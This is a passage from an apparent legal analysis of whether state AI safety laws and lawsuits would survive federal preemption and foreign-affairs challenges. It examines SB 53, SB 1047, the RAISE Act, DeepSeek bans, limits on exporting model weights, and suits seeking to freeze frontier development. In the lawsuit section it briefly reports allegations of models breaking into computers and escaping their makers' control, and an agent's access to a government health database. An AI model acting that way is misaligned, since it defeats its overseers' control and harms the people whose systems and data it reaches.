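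The Justice Department can sue a state directly. Notice & Comment's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy* noted, before the president signed his order, that the department did not need it to do so.

A court can decline to decide a claim that is brought too early. In *Pacific Gas & Electric*, the Supreme Court ruled on California's freeze on new reactors but not on a companion provision about storing spent fuel, because nobody knew whether the state would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. New York's disclosure statement requirement has a fixed start date, so it is ready for a challenge. A claim about reporting duties that New York's AI office might add would have to wait for an actual rule. So would a claim that California might demand export-controlled data.

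### One application or the whole law

A party can challenge a law in all its uses (a facial challenge) or only in its use against that party (an as-applied challenge). Under the usual test, from *United States v. Salerno* (1987), a facial challenge succeeds only if the law could not be valid in any circumstances. Whether a challenger can meet that test often depends on the preemption theory. If a state has regulated in a field closed to the states, every use of its law is invalid. An obstacle claim more often depends on what the state demands and from whom.

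*California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987) shows how a facial claim can fail. A company mining limestone in a national forest argued that federal law barred California from requiring any permit. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, 5–4, because the state might impose only conditions that were compatible with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States*, the Court likewise left in place only one provision, which told police to check the immigration status of some people they stopped, because it wanted to see how state courts would interpret it. It left room for later challenges.

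An injunction won by one developer may not protect others. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. The case concerned a federal policy, but the reasoning should also cover orders against state officials. If OpenAI won an injunction against SB 53, California could still enforce the law against Anthropic until Anthropic sued or an appeals court settled the question. An injunction won by the federal government could protect every developer, which is one reason a Justice Department lawsuit would threaten the states more than a developer's would.

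### What would be left of SB 53

If a court finds part of a state law invalid, state law decides whether the rest survives. California courts ask whether the remaining text makes sense and works without the invalid part, and whether the legislature would have passed the remaining text alone. SB 53 has a severability clause, which creates a presumption that the legislature would have done so. Its main duties also work separately, since a developer can report an incident whether or not it also sends the state summaries of its internal risks.

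Suppose Congress created a mandatory testing program that depended on keeping the results secret, and a court held that SB 53's requirement for internal-risk summaries obstructed the program. The court could strike only the subdivision that requires the summaries. Or it could keep the summaries and bar California only from demanding federal test results, since the law requires a summary of the developer's assessments, not the underlying data.

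The table assumes that a challenger has won on each ground, including some that would probably fail today.

| What the court holds | What California loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law forbids disclosing certain data | Its demand for those data | Every duty, without the protected data |
| The internal-risk summaries obstruct a federal program | The summaries | Frameworks, release reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections |
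| SB 53 cannot cover a French company that never offered its model in California | Enforcement against that company | The whole act for everyone else |
| A penalty would interfere with a military project | That penalty | The developer's duties for its commercial models |
| The safety of frontier models is a federal field | Frameworks and release reports, and probably incident reports | Perhaps the whistleblower protections |
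| The act as a whole intrudes on foreign affairs | All the duties on developers | The state's plan for public computing |

CalCompute is a proposed public cloud computing cluster for research. It has nothing to do with foreign policy, so a court would have no reason to strike it down along with the safety rules.

SB 53 also stops cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If a court struck down the duties SB 53 imposes on developers because they conflicted with a particular federal program, it would have to decide whether the ban on local rules survived. If the ban fell too, San Francisco could adopt its own ordinance, as long as the ordinance avoided the same conflict.

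## Stricter kinds of state AI law, tested one by one

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do well under most of the tests because they mainly require developers to write safety documents and report incidents. States have considered banning the release of dangerous models, and several have restricted a Chinese model. Courts would probably treat these stronger measures very differently from one another, and a strict law that applies to everyone can be easier to defend than a mild one that names a country.

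### A ban on releasing a dangerous model

California came close to such a ban in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

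The bill defined critical harms to include mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million in damage. It also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, which Governor Hochul's amendments later removed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, so a New York judge could have stopped a release.

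Both bans would probably pass the dormant foreign affairs test for the same reasons as SB 53. They applied to developers of every nationality, and states have long banned products they consider too dangerous, such as fireworks. A challenger might point out that SB 1047 required defenses against "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded hackers, many of whom work for governments. But a judge who asks whether a company could keep such hackers out is assessing the hackers' skill, not deciding, as Oregon's judges did in *Zschernig*, whether a foreign government treats Americans fairly.

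The word "unreasonable" could cause more trouble, because judges usually decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing it against the benefits. A developer could argue that releasing a model would help American companies fix software flaws before foreign hackers found them. The state judge would then have to decide how much weight to give a national security benefit, and federal officials could give specific evidence about it. They have no comparable opportunity when a state law only requires a company to publish a document.

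The June 2026 early-access program would not protect a developer from the ban, because federal testers do not approve models for release. The result could change if Congress created an approval system. A state that banned a federally approved model would be overriding a federal decision, and the obstacle claim would be strong unless Congress had allowed such bans. Congress allows them for pesticides, which states may ban even after the Environmental Protection Agency has registered them. The House draft bill would also change the result, since its three-year bar covers state rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

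Under current law, the ban is most vulnerable when applied to military work. The 2025 New York text had no exception for federal contracts. It did exclude "complying with federal or state laws" from its definition of deployment, which would help a developer that delivered a model under a compulsory Defense Production Act order. A company that voluntarily signed a Pentagon contract could not easily use that exclusion, because no law required it to sign. It would have to rely on intergovernmental immunity, and would probably win on the same reasoning as the detention company in *GEO Group*. The ban would still apply to commercial releases.

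New York's ban also reached too far geographically. Like the final act, it covered frontier models developed in New York wherever they were released, including one that a company trained in Albany and released only in Japan. A court could block the ban in such cases and leave the rest in force.

SB 1047 had one provision close to a federal export rule. It would have required operators of very large computing clusters to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The November 2026 chip rule requires exporters to consider a related question about data centers that serve companies based in China. The California check would have applied to every customer, wherever it was based, and a company could have complied with both rules.

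The New York text held a developer responsible for harm that someone else inflicted with its model only if the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" and the other person's conduct was a foreseeable, probable consequence of it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final New York law dropped this language. It would be worth restoring for a release ban, because it resembles the ordinary injury law that state courts have always applied.

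A release ban should therefore survive a facial preemption challenge today, though courts would block some applications to military models and to releases outside the state.

### A law against a named foreign model

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a free chatbot. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred the chatbot from state government devices on January 31, and Hochul in New York and Governor Glenn Youngkin in Virginia did the same in February.

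These restrictions single out a company because of its ties to China, which is why Montana's TikTok ban failed in court, but they are much safer legally because each state was deciding what software its own employees could run. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court barred Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), it let a Massachusetts agency set labor terms for its own construction project, as a private owner could. Keeping an app off state phones is closer to *Boston Harbor*, since it protects the state's own data and networks.

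A device rule also leaves everyone else free to use the product. In 2023 a federal judge in Austin upheld Texas's TikTok ban on state devices against a free-speech challenge from university researchers, noting that they could still use the app on their own phones. Congress had barred TikTok from federal devices the year before, so the states were following a federal example.

A state could lose this protection by imposing a broader restriction. If Texas refused to hire any contractor that used DeepSeek anywhere in its business, it would be punishing companies for conduct unconnected to their work for the state, as Massachusetts did in *Crosby* and New Jersey did in *Kyocera*.

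A ban on offering DeepSeek to the public would probably fail. A judge in the Ninth Circuit would apply *Movsesian*, with *Alario* as a close example. Abbott's announcement warned about infiltration by the Chinese Communist Party, the kind of statement Judge Molloy used as evidence of Montana's purpose. The result is less certain in Florida or Texas, where *Movsesian* is not binding and a security motive may help the state.

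An obstacle claim would add to the state's problems. The Commerce Department can restrict technology from countries it considers foreign adversaries, and in June 2024 it used that power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software. It can also let a company keep operating under conditions. A state ban would take that option away from federal officials, much as the Massachusetts boycott reduced the president's leverage over Burma. But the department's power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and trial judges have disagreed about whether that act displaces state law.

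DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models, so an American hospital can run one on its own servers without sending any data to China. If a state banned the models as well as the company's app, the ban would be harder to defend as a privacy measure because it would also cover that hospital. A judge could reasonably conclude that privacy was not the real purpose.

The state could improve its chances by not naming DeepSeek in the law. It could require any chatbot company to tell residents where it stores their conversations and to protect those conversations to a set standard. Either DeepSeek or an American company might fail that standard. Congress could also authorize state bans, as it authorized states to divest from Sudan in 2007.

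### Limits on exporting weights or on foreign nationals' access

A state law barring developers from sending a frontier model's weights abroad without the state's permission is the design most likely to be preempted. The state would be licensing exports, where the argument that federal law leaves no room for state regulation is strongest.

The state could argue that its law conflicts with nothing because no listed federal control on model weights now exists. But the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted such a control and then withdrew it, which looks more like a decision that exporters should not need a license than like the Coast Guard's inaction on propeller guards in *Sprietsma*. Copying a federal control would not help the state either if a court accepted that federal law occupies the field, because *Arizona v. United States* bars even matching state rules in such a field.

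A challenger could also invoke the Foreign Commerce Clause. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold timber from state land on the condition that buyers partly process it in Alaska before shipping it out, and a company that exported logs to Japan sued. Federal rules set a similar condition for timber from national forests in Alaska, but the Supreme Court held that those rules did not show that Congress had authorized Alaska's condition. A state defending limits on weights would therefore need clear authorization from Congress, and evidence that federal officials also worry about foreign theft would not be enough.

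A rule that kept foreign nationals away from weights inside the state would raise a different objection, that it interferes with federal control over immigration. In *Truax v. Raich* (1915), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law requiring that at least 80 percent of workers at most businesses be voters or native-born citizens. The Court decided the case on equal protection, but it also reasoned that a state that denied immigrants ordinary work would in effect be deciding whether they could live there, which is a federal decision.

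A judge choosing the narrowest ground would probably rule on equal protection without deciding the export question. Many of the engineers who build frontier models are foreign nationals whom federal officials have allowed to work in the United States, so the practical harm would be easy to show. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic would not help the state, because Congress has given Commerce, but not the states, some power to control what foreign nationals see.

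A security rule that applies regardless of nationality could achieve much of the same protection. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable measures against unauthorized access before they began training. A state could also limit access to the weights to employees who need them for their work, and require any outside recipient, in the United States or abroad, to meet the same security standard. That rule should survive unless the state tries to block a particular transfer that federal officials have licensed.

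### An agreement with a foreign government or safety institute

New York's AI office might want to work with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and is part of a government department. The Compact Clause, in Article I, section 10, forbids a state to "enter into any Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power without the consent of Congress.

Read literally, the clause would cover almost any arrangement. Chief Justice Roger Taney came close to that reading in *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), a case about the Vermont governor's attempt to hand a murder suspect over to Canada without a treaty. Taney thought even an informal understanding could be an agreement, but he wrote for only four of the eight justices who took part, so his opinion is not binding.

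The Court later adopted a looser reading of the Compact Clause. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), it explained that the clause targets arrangements that increase the states' political power at the expense of the federal government. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it applied that reading to uphold an interstate tax compact that Congress had never approved. Each member could withdraw and could reject the commission's rules. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the Court also looked for a joint regulatory body and for terms that made one state's action depend on another's.

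All three later cases involved arrangements among American states. A judge could decide that a deal with a foreign government deserves more suspicion, since the framers worried especially about foreign influence. Judge Shubb did not do so when he rejected the compact claim against California's carbon market, which shares permits with Quebec. His ruling is the best precedent for a state AI agreement, but it comes from a single trial court.

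Under this approach, New York and the British institute could sign a nonbinding memorandum to exchange published reports, compare testing methods and train each other's staff. Both would keep all their powers and be free to leave. If New York instead promised to accept British test results in place of its own requirements, set up a joint board to decide disputes, and could not withdraw for five years, the agreement would need the consent of Congress. It might also count as a treaty, which a state may not make even with consent.

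A state can often get the same benefit without an agreement. The unenacted Illinois bill, for example, would have accepted the European Union's safety rules without promising the EU anything, and Illinois could have withdrawn that acceptance at any time. This would not have been a compact, although it would have tied the state's rules to decisions made abroad.

Export controls would limit even a modest memorandum. If a confidential incident report contains controlled technology, sending it from Albany to London is an export, and the state office would be the exporter. The memorandum should therefore exclude controlled technology or require a federal license before anyone sends it.

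The result could also change if the president made an agreement on the same subject. The federal testing center, CAISI, already works with the British institute. If an executive agreement made CAISI the only American channel for British test results, a separate New York arrangement would interfere with the kind of international commitment the Supreme Court protected in *Garamendi*. New York could fairly reply that *Medellín* tied the earlier cases to claims settlement, and AI testing is not claims settlement. That argument would be much harder to sustain if the federal government had evidence of a specific disruption.

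### A court order halting development

A state can also restrict AI without passing a new law. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, led by Irreplaceable Education Fund, filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

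The plaintiffs rely on a California statute that lets private parties sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five:

- letting AI systems improve themselves, one generation after another
- building AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
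- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that can slip out of their makers' control

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. As evidence, they cite warnings from the companies' own executives and incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face and an agent's access to an Australian government health database.

According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the nonprofits want an order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The order would also bar AI systems from conducting AI research autonomously. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of November 13.

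The companies could raise preemption against an injunction just as they could against a statute. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), a labor case, the Supreme Court treated a state damages award as a form of regulation, and an order to stop work regulates more directly. But a preemption defense does not by itself move a case to federal court, so the defense might be decided by a state judge, who would not have to follow *Movsesian*.

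The plaintiffs have a good initial argument under the dormant foreign affairs test, because nuisance and unfair competition are traditional subjects of state law and the statute applies to every kind of business. The scope of the order is harder to defend. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a California judge would be forbidding research in Britain. The order would also leave Chinese developers untouched, and federal officials would surely say that it damaged the United States' position.

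The defense objections are stronger. Some of the defendants supply models to the military, and an order covering all development would stop that work too. A court would have to exempt federal projects, and a Defense Production Act order would protect a company that obeyed it. The exemption might be hard to define, since one training run can produce both the commercial and the military version.

The plaintiffs may lose under state law before a judge reaches any of this. They probably have standing. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the nonprofits say they diverted resources to deal with the threat, and the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). But California courts can refuse an injunction that would draw them into complex economic policy, and they presume that state law does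 not govern conduct outside the state. The order would also go well beyond SB 1047, which the governor vetoed even though it would have stopped only unreasonably dangerous releases.

State officials have asked for narrower orders. On September 28, Florida asked a state court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safety guardrails (The Next Web, *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, 2026). The state argued that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". A federal judge had already sent the underlying lawsuit back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

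The Florida motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

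Florida's version is easier to defend because the company could keep working once it met the condition. An order limited to proven conduct in the state, such as testing hacking agents on a poorly isolated network, would be even easier to defend. A broad ruling for the oil companies in *Suncor* could defeat even a limited order if the harm crossed state lines. If Boulder wins that case, federal law would be less of an obstacle for the plaintiffs in the AI cases, but they would still have to justify the breadth of the orders they seek.

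### Comparing the designs

| Design | Foreign affairs | Federal statutes and presidential policy | Defense | Export controls and foreign trade | Likely result today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous releases | Low risk | Low risk until Congress acts | High risk for military models | Low risk if limited to in-state release | Mostly survives |
| DeepSeek ban on state devices | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk | Survives |
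| Statewide DeepSeek ban | High risk in the Ninth Circuit, uncertain elsewhere | Real risk from Commerce's powers | Low risk | High risk, because it targets one country's product | Probably fails |
| State license to export weights | High risk | Real risk | Some risk | Very high risk | Fails |
| Ban on foreign nationals' access | High risk | Real risk | Some risk | High risk, plus equal protection | Fails |
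| Nonbinding foreign memorandum | Low risk | Low risk unless an executive agreement covers the subject | Low risk | Risk only if it shares controlled data | Survives |
| Binding foreign agreement | Some risk | High risk without Congress's consent | Low risk | Same as above | Fails without consent |
| Court order halting all development | Some risk, more for work abroad | Depends partly on *Suncor* | High risk | Some risk for work abroad | Probably fails, perhaps on state law |

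The most useful drafting choice is to treat all countries alike. A legislature can base its rule on computing power, dangerous capabilities or weak security, and apply it to any company that meets the criteria, wherever it is based. The drawback for sponsors is that they may want to campaign against China, and their speeches can undermine careful drafting.

Findings should describe harm to residents. SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would be debilitating "in the state", which tied the law to local hospitals and power lines. But its findings warned about the "proliferation of weapons of mass destruction", a phrase that a challenger would quote to argue that California was conducting arms control.

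If a state clause deferring to federal licenses exempted everything that federal law permits, it would exempt nearly every release, because no federal law now forbids releases. The clause could instead exempt any transfer that a federal license specifically authorizes and any act that a federal order or contract requires. SB 53's contract exception covers only some of these cases.

The 2025 New York text had a good model for protecting information. State officials could demand a developer's full safety protocol, and the developer could withhold only what federal law barred it from disclosing. That would have kept export-controlled details out of state files without letting a company decide what else was too sensitive to share.
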